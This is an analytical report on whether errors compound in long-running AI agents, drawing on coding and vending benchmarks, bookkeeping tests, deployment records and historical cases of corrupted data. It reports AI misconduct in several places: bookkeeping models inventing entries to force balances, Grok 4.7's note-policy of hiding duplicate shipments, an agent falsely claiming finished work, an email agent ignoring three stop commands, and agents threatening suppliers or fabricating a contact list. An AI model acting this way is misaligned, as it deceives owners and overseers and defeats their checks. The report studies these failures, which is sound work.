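The benchmark provides little evidence on whether errors compound. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but 20 coin tosses would give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. Progress was fastest in the first four rounds, and Chen and colleagues suggest that agents solve the easy requirements first, leaving the hard ones for later. An agent could therefore struggle in round 15 even if its earlier work contained no errors.

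The results show rapid progress. Within each company, newer models always scored higher than older ones, and the gains were largest among models from 2026.

### A year with a vending machine

The individual steps in running a business are not difficult, but an agent has to do them well for a long time. The first version of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agents ordered goods by email, set prices, had a helper agent stock the machine and paid a $2 daily fee. They saw only the last 30,000 tokens of their history but could keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

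Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for one human in a five-hour session. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that derailed.

Most derailments began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent assumed on the morning of that day that the goods had arrived. It told the helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported an error because the delivery came later in the day. Waiting would have solved the problem, but in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

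The agents assumed that a scheduled event had already happened and reasoned from that assumption, as with the false note about Halden. At least one recovered the way the bookkeeping agent could. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business, but much later it reread an old email, noticed that the delivery had arrived after it tried to restock, and began selling again.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents failed when their context windows filled up. The day each model's sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day its window filled, and they conclude that memory limits don't explain the breakdowns. This evidence is thin, because the correlation is based on nine averages, one per model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its window was full, the correlation rises to 0.81. Three of the nine models stopped selling within a week after the window filled.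 Old messages drop out of view once the window is full, so an agent that failed weeks later may also have been missing a record it needed. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, so a full window evidently didn't stop a capable model at once.

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Agents get better tools for notes and reminders. An agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year. The scores below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

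| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the $500 each agent starts with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year and show no signs of getting worse. This is a large change from 2025, when every model on average stopped selling before the end of its run. Because the leading models now stay steady over the 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a simulated year, simple loss of coherence no longer seems to be their main limit in this setting.

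Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's result. The estimate is based on a calculation, not on a person playing through the year. The gap is probably due more to poor bargaining and choice of suppliers than to failure to stay on task.

An agent can also score low without losing track of its business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth. The model recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

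A high balance also doesn't mean that an agent's records are right. Andon Labs remarks that models misremember prices all the time, and a vending machine can make money anyway. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. This was deliberate dishonesty, but a mistaken policy could persist in the notes in the same way.

Other simulations cover online shops and a supermarket. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents operate vending machines at several sites. The paper points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some newer benchmarks therefore also attribute gains and losses to particular actions.

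### Closing the books every month

AccountingBench, a bookkeeping test from 2025, comes closest to the furniture firm's situation. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes how Penrose, a New York company, used a year of data from a real business to test whether popular models could close the business's books. Closing the books means bringing the ledger into agreement with bank statements and other outside records at the end of a month. The next month starts from the resulting balances.

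Penrose reported that the best models' books were close to correct in the first months but later drifted from the true figures. When the numbers didn't match, models sometimes made entries only to force a balance.

Such an entry is worse than an ordinary mistake because it disables the check that should catch mistakes. Suppose the ledger lists the €4,200 payment to Halden Timber, but the money never left the bank. At the end of the month, the bank account holds €4,200 more than the ledger shows. This difference is the owner's best chance of discovering the false note. If the agent removes the difference by recording €4,200 of "other income", the totals agree, the month closes, and the books now contain two errors that cancel out, so next month's check will also pass.

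Penrose sells accounting software that uses AI, so it has an interest in showing that general-purpose models need help with this work. The models it tested are also several generations old. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a newer test, in which DualEntry, another vendor, tried 19 models on 101 accounting workflows. The best model was 77.3% accurate, but the tasks were separate, so errors could not carry over from one to the next as they could in Penrose's test. No independent group appears to have repeated the month-by-month test with the models of late 2026.

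### Inherited damage, harder tasks or lost coherence

If an agent does worse in month six than in month one, there are at least three possible reasons. It may be working with damaged code or records, the tasks may have become harder, or the agent may have lost track of what it is doing. Damaged code or records need repair, harder tasks need a better model or a person, and an agent that has lost track may only need a fresh session.

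To tell the reasons apart, researchers would have to give agents the same late task in four situations. Existing tests cover three of them.

| | Clean code | The agent's own earlier code |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh session** | SWE-Milestone, independent | SlopCodeBench |
| **Continuing session** | No test | SWE-Milestone, continuous |

Comparing results along a row would measure inherited damage, since only the code differs, and comparing them down a column would measure loss of coherence. Neither comparison is possible with the published scores because SlopCodeBench and SWE-Milestone use different tasks. SWE-Milestone compares two opposite corners of the table, which rules out harder tasks as the explanation, but the code and the session both differ between those corners.

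Other results from SWE-Milestone point towards inherited damage. In the middle of a series, agents needed up to about 17% fewer steps than they did on the same milestones in fresh sessions, because they already knew the project. Later, the work took more steps as errors accumulated and required more debugging. SlopCodeBench gives weaker support. Its agents got worse even though every step began with a fresh session, so an overly long conversation cannot be the reason.

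The early Vending-Bench runs, by contrast, failed because the agent misunderstood the state of its business. The goods were usually in storage and there was often money in the account, so a new agent that understood the situation could have carried on. Resetting the context might have rescued those businesses, but it would not fix a program full of regressions.

### Longer runs and what supports them

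Agents now work on software for far longer than these benchmarks require. Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 worked on coding problems for days at a time in their tests. The strongest agents in SWE-Milestone, which date from early 2026, finished a whole series in three to nineteen hours. Newer models would probably do better on SWE-Milestone, as progress on SWE-CI and Vending-Bench suggests.

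Extra time alone does not seem to help much. One harness in SWE-Milestone allowed up to 3,000 rounds of the agent's loop per milestone and automatically resumed stopped sessions. With this harness, GPT-5.3 Codex took more than twice as long as with OpenAI's own harness and scored slightly lower.

How agents spent their time mattered more. Within each harness, models that read and searched more of the project before changing it tended to score higher. The worst results came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files but rarely ran tests, while the best went with moderate rather than constant testing. These are only associations, and a stronger model may both read more and write better code. But rereading the project also seems to be how agents recover from compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 read heavily for a short period after each major compaction, which let it rebuild its picture of the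 project from the code instead of relying on the summary.

Software suits this approach because the code is always available to read and tests finish within minutes. The bookkeeping agent's closest equivalent to a test is comparing its records with the bank statement, which only works if the agent can't invent an entry to make the totals match.

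## Records of agents in real use over weeks and months

Records from deployed agents can show how long errors last and who finds them. They are poor at showing how many errors occur, because a mistake in real use gets counted only if somebody notices it, whereas a benchmark comes with the right answers, so its designers can count every mistake.

Three detailed records appeared in mid-2026. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents the failures of a personal assistant. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a coding agent that worked on the same program for eight months. *Written by AI, Managed by AI* (Zhang and Song, 2026), the closest earlier study that Helwig found, follows one software project through 391 consecutive sessions.

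| Record | The agent's work | Period | What the authors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | About 40 scheduled jobs and a chat service for one user | Eight weeks | 22 failures that went unnoticed at first |
| Helwig | A research program of 633,000 lines | Eight months, the last two with automatic logging | 85 failures in 78,933 runs of the memory software |
| Zhang and Song | Rebuilding an app of about 80,000 lines | About a month | 65 corrections by the project's owner in 95 sessions |

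In each case, an author designed the system, ran it and judged the results. Models helped write all the papers, and a model wrote all of Zhang and Song's text. Nobody ran the same work without the new memory design, so any improvement could also have come from newer models or from practice. The records can show that a kind of failure happens, but three systems are too few to show how common it is.

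### Failures that raised no alarm

Wu's assistant uses OpenClaw, runs on a single Mac and stores more than 1,100 notes. Wu protected it with 4,286 unit tests, which check individual pieces of code, and 827 checks of the wider system. Wu included a failure in the record if it reached the running system, the automatic indicators showed no problem for a while, and Wu later completed a full investigation. Twenty-two failures met these conditions between 9 April and 2 June 2026.

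| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed step or misleading diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |
| Error message lost or stripped of its cause | 5 | A digest failed for two days with only "502: Bad Gateway"; the cause was a used-up free quota |
| Code based on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
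| Fabricated output | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that never happened |
| Quirk of the operating system | 1 | A monitoring script crashed and stayed off for seven days |

Eighteen of the 22 were therefore faults that any long-running software can have. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest, backups to an external drive failed because macOS denied scheduled programs access to it. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations over several weeks before finding the cause in the operating system's log.

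The 13-hour failure began when the agent finished a task and saved a "task complete" note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The harness treated any text in that file as a signal to start a routine in which the model replied with a short code if nothing needed attention. The harness removed that code from outgoing messages, so the user got no answers. The note was true, but the agent had no information about the file's special function.

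Delays like these could make errors compound. If agent A's errors in the model above lasted 60 days on average instead of ten, each would cause 1.2 others, as agent B's do. But most of Wu's failures were software faults, so the delay in finding false notes may be longer or shorter.

### From a malformed character to a false crisis

The crisis report came from a nightly job that looked for connections among about 290 notes. The job sent the notes to a model in parts and then asked the model to combine the results.

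1. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The program hit an error while writing its request to the model, so the request broke off in the middle.
3. The software that passes requests to the model rejected this one and returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", which means that the request was badly formed.
4. A logging function printed this message on the channel meant for results, so the program saved it as if it were the model's findings.
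5. In the final step, the model received a collection of these error messages and a request to find signals that cut across subjects. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models.)
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The error message was accurate, as was the bank's reply about Halden Timber. The trouble began when the software stored it as something else. The most important of the several safeguards Wu added was a single operator that sends diagnostic messages to the error channel.

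Two more fabrications came from misplaced or unlabeled text. In one, the system had saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to change a security setting. In the other, the system gave the model a list of research papers without marking its source, and the model announced a software release that had not happened.

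A simple script, not a model, produced the fourth fabrication. When a weekly review failed, the script filled the report with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. Models therefore invented something in only three of the 22 incidents, although the paper's title and abstract emphasise this kind of failure.

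### Who noticed

A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, often because a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, and these readings continued to find more failures than the automatic checks did. Wu warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The owner of the furniture firm, who reads one report a week, would probably catch fewer of them.

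Wu also had a model review the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own code, but it also wrongly reported that a complete text was cut off.

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents, asking mainly whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught each one and whether the checks added afterwards would stop the same kind of failure. The earlier checks could not have fully caught any of the 15, though they could have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking the relevant part of the system. The later checks would at least partly block 13 of the 15.

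The 0% follows almost entirely from how Wu chose the incidents. A failure that a check caught straight away would have had no silent period, so it would not be in the record. Wu makes this point about the unit tests but presents the 0% as a finding about the system checks. The checks may have prevented many failures that the record leaves out.

The 87% is Wu's judgment of what the new checks can do, not a count of recurring failures they stopped. Wu tested some of the checks by deliberately recreating ten known incidents, and they caught all ten. Such tests are needed because checks can also fail silently. For months, 67 of Wu's checks passed every time without running any code.

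The record also leaves out failures that nobody had found by the end of the study. By then the assistant had been running for about 90 days, so a failure that takes 60 days to notice could appear only if it began in the first 30. Long-lasting failures are therefore probably more common than the record suggests. To estimate how many errors remain hidden, an independent reviewer would have to compare a random sample of the agent's notes and reports with the original sources. Neither Wu nor Helwig reports such a check.

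### When the memory software stops working

Helwig is mainly concerned that an agent's memory can fail while everyone still relies on it. In Helwig's system, small programs called hooks run automatically at set moments, such as when a session starts or a message arrives. They search the memory, add relevant entries to the context and save new ones. Each run records whether it succeeded.

Hooks ran 78,933 times between 2 July and 30 August 2026 and failed 85 times. All but one of the failures came in the first three weeks.

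| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Database faults and conflicts | 34 |
| Text encoding on the first day | 20 |
| Faults while saving material from sessions | 17 |
| Control characters in stored text | 14 |

Repairs ended most of these problems. Four failures stopped for no known reason, which Helwig attributes to luck. The overall failure rate is about 0.1%, but this measures only whether the software ran, so a hook that stores a false note without crashing counts as a success.

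Eleven health checks run at the start of each session, including checks that the system has indexed recent material, the memory files are intact, and the search software responds. One check compares the hooks that should have run with those that left a record, because a program that has stopped running cannot report its own failure. The agent and the owner then see one line, which reports either that all eleven checks passed or what is wrong and how to fix it. The checks use fixed rules, so no model has to judge the state of its own memory.

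Helwig lists the remaining gaps. A hook can crash before it writes its record, the log can fail, and a fault in the middle of a session is not reported until the next session begins.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory failure of this kind that occurred while a model was being trained, with compaction, on tasks that can take more than 300 tool calls. In one training run, the requested summaries did not fit in the available context, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, the average task grew from 22 turns to 30, and more attempts ran out of time.

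Even so, the run kept producing completed attempts and scores. The extra turns didn't identify the fault, because agents may also take more turns when they do more useful work or repeat actions to earn reward. A count of failed summaries would have shown the fault directly. The effects of such a fault can also outlast the run, because a model in training may learn habits that suit an agent with a broken memory. The tasks were much shorter than weeks of office work, but the case shows that nearly every compaction can fail without stopping the system.

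### Work that agents overlooked or mislabelled

In three consecutive sessions early in Helwig's project, the agent proposed building a part of the program that already existed but was not in use. The relevant design documents were in the context each time, so better search would not have helped. The proposals stopped after Helwig required the agent to consult an inventory before proposing anything new and set the harness to warn it when something similar existed. Helwig cannot tell which change helped, and has published a plan to switch off the warnings for 14 days and count the repeated proposals.

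Too many reminders can also do harm because people learn to skip them. Warnings about outdated claims once appeared on roughly four in five messages about building, investigating or deciding something. After Helwig added a stricter filter, the harness inserted reminders in only three of 14 such messages over ten days, and two of those three were automatic messages that nobody was reading.

Helwig's system also suggests which decisions and failed approaches to remember. Of 340 suggestions, the agent and its owner kept 106. A system that stored every suggestion would have held more than twice as many rejected entries as useful ones, though the rejected entries were not necessarily false.

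Zhang and Song recorded a case in which one error produced many. Their agents used short codes for parts of the project. In session 136, an agent wrote from memory that TD-01 was a plugin, when it was a library of shared components. The mistake spread to 13 labels in different files, and correcting it halted development for a whole session.

Notes could also mislead the agents even when every entry was accurate. One file mixed final decisions with earlier discussion, and in later sessions an agent could not tell the two apart and put rejected proposals into new designs. In session 215, an agent reported that a new working procedure was in place, but the owner searched the files and found that the agent had never created the necessary section.

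The owner then separated the notes into a short description of the current state, which the agent overwrites, and a log of past sessions, which it reads only when needed. Corrections per session fell by a third, from 45 in 57 sessions to 20 in 38. If the true rate had not changed, a difference this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Failures of the kind seen in session 215 fell from nine to none. That drop is less likely to be due to chance, but the person who classified the failures had also designed the change.

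Fewer corrections can also mean that the owner is checking less. By this time, the owner's messages were mostly as short as "Let's start" or "Continue". In session 373, a test revealed that a planned part of the app had never been built, because designs from sessions 138 and 168 didn't match. The gap had gone unnoticed for most of the period in which the record shows no serious failures. Both design files contained their creation dates, so the agent could trace the cause within one session.

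### A lost instruction and a real inbox

The best-known case of an agent losing an instruction happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes the screenshots. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and according to Yue, the agent lost the instruction.

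The agent began deleting old emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes sent three messages telling it to stop. It carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to end the program.

Yue's explanation is plausible, since compaction usually removed the rule when Wang and colleagues tested a very similar task. But nobody has published the summary from Yue's session, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the compaction explanation to Yue. In a later post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue mentions having earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" found in the agent's files, and perhaps having missed one. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones.

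### Shops run by agents

Anthropic and Andon Labs have tested agents in real shops since 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first, a small self-service shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent kept notes on balances and expected income because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for a discount code, it announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic says that learning and memory were "substantial challenges" in this phase.

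On 31 March 2025, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah about restocking. The next morning it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, the team said somebody had modified the agent to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. After giving this explanation, the agent returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered, so it is unclear whether the false note helped.

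Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports much better results with newer models. The agent now had a database of customers and orders, and its inventory always showed what each item had cost. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required procedures one of the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory, but it also changed the models and tools. The agents still needed a lot of human help. Staff also tried to trick them, which caused many of their mistakes.

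Andon Labs counted seven vending machines, six models and more than 500 users in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment has since grown to include shops and cafés.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' store in San Francisco, created an attendance policy and later forgot it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after a reminder of the policy. HRKatha (2026) adds that the employee had received warnings and extra training over several months, so the lapse was only partial. A forgotten attendance rule is hard to notice because the only sign is that nothing happens when somebody arrives late.

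### False beliefs shared between agents

In the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, several agents work side by side and can copy one another's mistakes. Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* describes 15 agents, each with its own computer, in an experiment that had been running for a year. After each session, every agent writes a summary that serves as its long-term memory.

While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents accepted that the list existed, and the mistake wasted more than eight hours, according to the project team's account in Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4*. The agents' agreement was not evidence that the list existed, because they had all got the idea from o3.

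Agents can also reject something true. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a Claude Opus agent that doubted whether it had posted a reply on a website. The page showed that there was one comment, but clicking on it opened an empty form for a new one. The agent concluded that it had imagined its reply. It was right to check an outside source, but it misread the page.

In August 2026, agents in the Village came to believe that people were pressuring one of them to give away money. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the commentator floomf2653, reconstructs what followed. The next day, Claude Opus 4.5 found a message in one of its own chats about sending all the money to someone. Because the message contradicted the story the agents had agreed on, it wrongly assumed that somebody had hacked or impersonated it, trusting the shared story over its own chat history.

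The agents have also tried to improve their memories. AI Digest describes a 2026 project in which they turned important rules into checklists and programs. GPT-5.5 wrote a script that blocks duplicate messages, so it no longer had to remember what it had already sent. Claude Opus 4.7 put seven rules in a file that it reads every session and moved the stories behind them to another file. It also tested whether it could retrieve what it had stored, and found defects. This kind of test can find missing entries but not false ones, such as an invented contact list.

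## How automated tools have corrupted scientific and business records

No AI agent has kept the same set of records for ten years, so nobody yet knows how long an agent's errors would last. Spreadsheets, scanners and accounting systems have been making silent errors for much longer, and researchers, courts and a public inquiry have traced what happened to those errors.

### Gene names that turned into dates

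Scientists refer to genes by short symbols, some of which look like dates. Microsoft Excel changed SEPT2 to 2-Sep and MARCH1 to 1-Mar without warning when someone opened a list containing them. Biologists described the problem in *BMC Bioinformatics* in 2004. Twelve years later, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) examined the data files that accompany papers in 18 journals. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6%) contained such errors. Even in *BMC Bioinformatics*, the rate was 13.8%.

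The 2016 paper got a lot of attention, so *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) checked whether scientists had become more careful. It confirmed errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 open-access genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 that had Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. The yearly share was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020, so the publicity had made no visible difference.

The second search found a higher overall rate than the first partly because it covered far more journals. It also detected gene names that had been turned into dates and then into numbers. If somebody changes the format of a damaged column from date to number, a SEPT2 entered in 2016 becomes 42615, Excel's count of days since the start of 1900, and a search for dates misses it.

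Advice about which spreadsheet software was safe for gene names went out of date too. In 2016, Google Sheets left the names alone and LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, converted them. By 2021 it was the other way round.

The committee responsible for human gene names eventually replaced symbols that Excel turns into dates, changing SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1. *HGNChelper*, a paper on a tool for correcting gene symbols, reports that the committee announced it had changed all such symbols. But old names remain in use, and the changes don't cover every species. *Gene Updater*, a paper on another correction tool, found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols that several journals published in June 2022.

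That tool repaired 22 of the 28 files. The other six contained entries such as 1-Mar, which can come from either MARC1 or MARCH1, and had no further details about the gene. Ziemann and colleagues had found that 166 of their 987 damaged files also lacked the information needed to work out the original names.

Some scientists argue that these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions. But other researchers reuse the files, and wrong names have spread from them into databases.

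### Protein labels copied from entry to entry

Laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of known proteins. For most of the others, software copies the label from a similar protein that already has one. If that label is wrong, software can later copy the error from the new entry to another protein.

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues measured how often databases mislabeled enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They checked 7,255 entries from 37 well-studied enzyme families in four databases against experimental findings about each family. In Swiss-Prot, where human curators review the entries, almost no labels were wrong in most families. In the three databases that relied mainly on software, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63%, depending on the group of enzymes. In one of them, GenBank NR, hardly any of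 the entries submitted in 1993 were wrong, but about 40% of those from 2005 were.

The model above predicts this rise when errors are copied faster than anyone repairs them (*b* > *r*). Schnoes and colleagues found single mislabelled proteins from early years that were later joined by similar proteins with the same wrong label. One protein labelled as mandelate racemase looks like a different enzyme, and 11 very similar entries have the same label. Copying may not explain the whole rise, because later proteins may have been harder to classify. The team also chose enzyme groups that are easy to confuse, so the error rates don't apply to proteins in general.

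There is clearer evidence that these errors are rarely corrected. When the team rechecked a random sample of 111 wrong entries, 107 still had the same label. GenBank NR is an archive, so only the scientists who submitted an entry can change its label. Its records also don't show how each entry got its label, so a scientist who corrects one entry can't find the copies. Even the team could not trace how the errors had spread.

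About 85% of the errors were overstatements, in which the label named an exact function when the evidence supported only membership of a broader group. Some labels had accurately described a whole group until somebody reused them without the word "domain" or "superfamily". Zhan and colleagues saw language models drop qualifications in much the same way when they wrote claims into memory.

Laboratory tests more than a decade later suggest that such errors persist. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* tested 122 proteins from one enzyme class and estimated that at least 78% of the class may be mislabeled.

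### Scanners that changed digits

In July 2013 a scanned building plan labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. The paper original had the right numbers. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* traced the fault to the way certain Xerox machines saved space. They cut each page into small images, grouped the ones that looked alike, and stored one from each group to use in place of the others. If a machine grouped a 6 with an 8, the scan showed a sharp 8 where the 6 had been.

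A safer version of the method also stores the difference between each piece and its replacement, so the software can rebuild the original exactly. Xerox appears to have left this step out.

The bug was eight years old and present on hundreds of thousands of machines, and nobody knows how many documents they altered. Kriesel describes two altered documents, both with errors that readers could spot from the content. In one, the larger room was listed with the smaller area, and in the other, costs that should have been in ascending order were not. Readers would usually have no such clue if a digit changed in an invoice number or a dose of medicine.

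Xerox first told customers that machines on factory settings were safe. Two days later, Kriesel reproduced the fault with the recommended compression setting and an even higher resolution. The company then confirmed that the bug could affect every compression mode, and released the first patches about a month after the discovery. The patches prevent new errors but can't correct eight years of old scans, and if the owner has thrown away the paper originals, the correct numbers may be lost. Xerox had no central list of customers, so it was unclear how many machines still needed the patch.

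### England's missing Covid-19 cases

England's health authorities found and repaired a much larger loss of data within about a week. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that 15,841 positive cases were missing from the daily figures between 25 September and 2 October 2020. The same fault kept these cases from contact tracers.

Accounts of the cause differ. According to the BBC's *Excel* (2020), the agency collected test results in an old Excel format that allowed only about 65,000 rows. Each test took up several rows, so a file had room for about 1,400 cases, and the software left off the rest. Dido Harding, who led the contact-tracing service, wrote in a letter on the UK Parliament website that the old format was not to blame and that the system had not uploaded some files because they had grown too large. In both accounts, a process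 that had worked for months failed because the number of tests had grown.

The laboratories still had the results, so the agency could transfer every missing case to the contact tracers by 1 am on 3 October, a few hours after it found the fault. The infected people had received their own results on time, but many of their contacts had gone for days without a warning.

Fetzer and Graeber (2021), in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, estimated the harm caused by the delay. The missing cases made up about 20% of all cases at the time, and by chance some areas had far more of them than others. Comparing areas, the researchers concluded that proper tracing of a case was associated with 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over the next six weeks. Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* puts the total at more than 125,000 extra infections and more than 1,500 deaths.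 That is nearly eight infections for each missing case, which is possible because each infected person can infect others. The estimate assumes the areas were otherwise comparable, but even a much smaller effect would mean that the harm continued for weeks after the data were complete.

### Shortfalls that the Post Office believed

British post offices began using the Horizon accounting system in 1999, and the people who ran the branches complained about errors almost immediately. Bugs sometimes made a branch's accounts show a loss that had not happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the technology company Fujitsu knew this before the system went into use.

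A gap between the accounts and the cash in a branch could mean that money was missing or that the accounts were wrong. The Post Office assumed that the money was missing. It demanded repayment from the branch managers, known as postmasters, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted many of them with Horizon's figures as evidence. (The models in Penrose's bookkeeping test did the opposite and invented entries that made real gaps disappear.)

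Courts also accepted Horizon's figures. In 2007 a judge heard evidence from a Fujitsu employee and ruled that the postmaster Lee Castleton's shortfall of £22,963.34 was "real, not illusory". The judge reasoned that the system's logic was correct, according to Post Office Scandal's *Ecce Chambers*. Castleton went bankrupt. The High Court found only in 2019 that Horizon had been "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020).

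By then, courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office had held thousands liable for losses that never occurred. According to The Independent, the inquiry's chairman did not rule out a link between Horizon and 13 suicides. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* reports that 9,100 people have received over £1.2 billion in compensation. The full history is still not public. In July 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) stated that the five remaining volumes of the inquiry's report needed some more months.

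The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the system could be wrong, so Horizon was not purely an accident. But the case shows that noticing an error doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Postmasters reported discrepancies for years, and the Post Office treated the discrepancies as evidence against them. If Halden Timber complains about an unpaid bill that the bookkeeping agent's ledger shows as paid, the owner may likewise assume that Halden is mistaken.

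### Records that AI tools write

The older tools altered, lost or miscalculated information, but AI tools can also add statements that have no source. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of transcriptions by OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent remark. Recordings with longer pauses were more likely to produce them. The tests date from 2023, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems.

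*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) is a more recent study of medical notes. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences that language models wrote from transcripts of consultations. The transcripts did not support 1.47% of the sentences, and the doctors rated 44% of those errors as major. The notes also left out 3.45% of what the transcripts contained.

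At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent. The 1.47% rate is an average over many combinations of models and instructions, and the better combinations made fewer errors. A doctor may catch an invented symptom by reading the note straight after the consultation, but a colleague who reads it a year later probably can't.

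False references have entered scientific papers in a similar way. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 fabricated references in roughly 50 (about 1%) of the 4,841 papers it had checked from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. References are unusually easy to check, because the cited work either exists or doesn't, but neither the authors nor the reviewers caught these.

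### Fixed faults and varying errors

Excel follows a fixed rule when it converts gene names to dates, so the damage is easy to recognise for anyone who knows the rule. A short program can search for dates in a column of genes. The program used by Abeysooriya and colleagues flagged 3,470 papers, of which only 34 were false alarms. A single remedy, such as a new gene name or a software patch, can also prevent a whole kind of error.

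A language model's errors are less uniform, as the document-editing experiments showed. An invented payment date looks like any other date, so a simple search won't find it, and correcting it doesn't prevent later errors.

One of the Xerox machines that Kriesel tested made the same errors every time, but another gave different wrong numbers in each of three scans of the same plan. Such variation can make errors easier to detect, because if two scans disagree, at least one must be wrong. Koenecke and colleagues used this principle to look for invented passages by transcribing the same recordings twice, though this method would miss an error that repeats exactly.

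Models can also find errors, which a spreadsheet or a scanner can't do without specific instructions. One model found errors when it reviewed the daily output of Wu's assistant. The repairs a model can make depend on what survives of the original. A model reviewing eight years of Xerox scans might find a list of costs out of order, but it couldn't reliably restore the original digit without the paper document.

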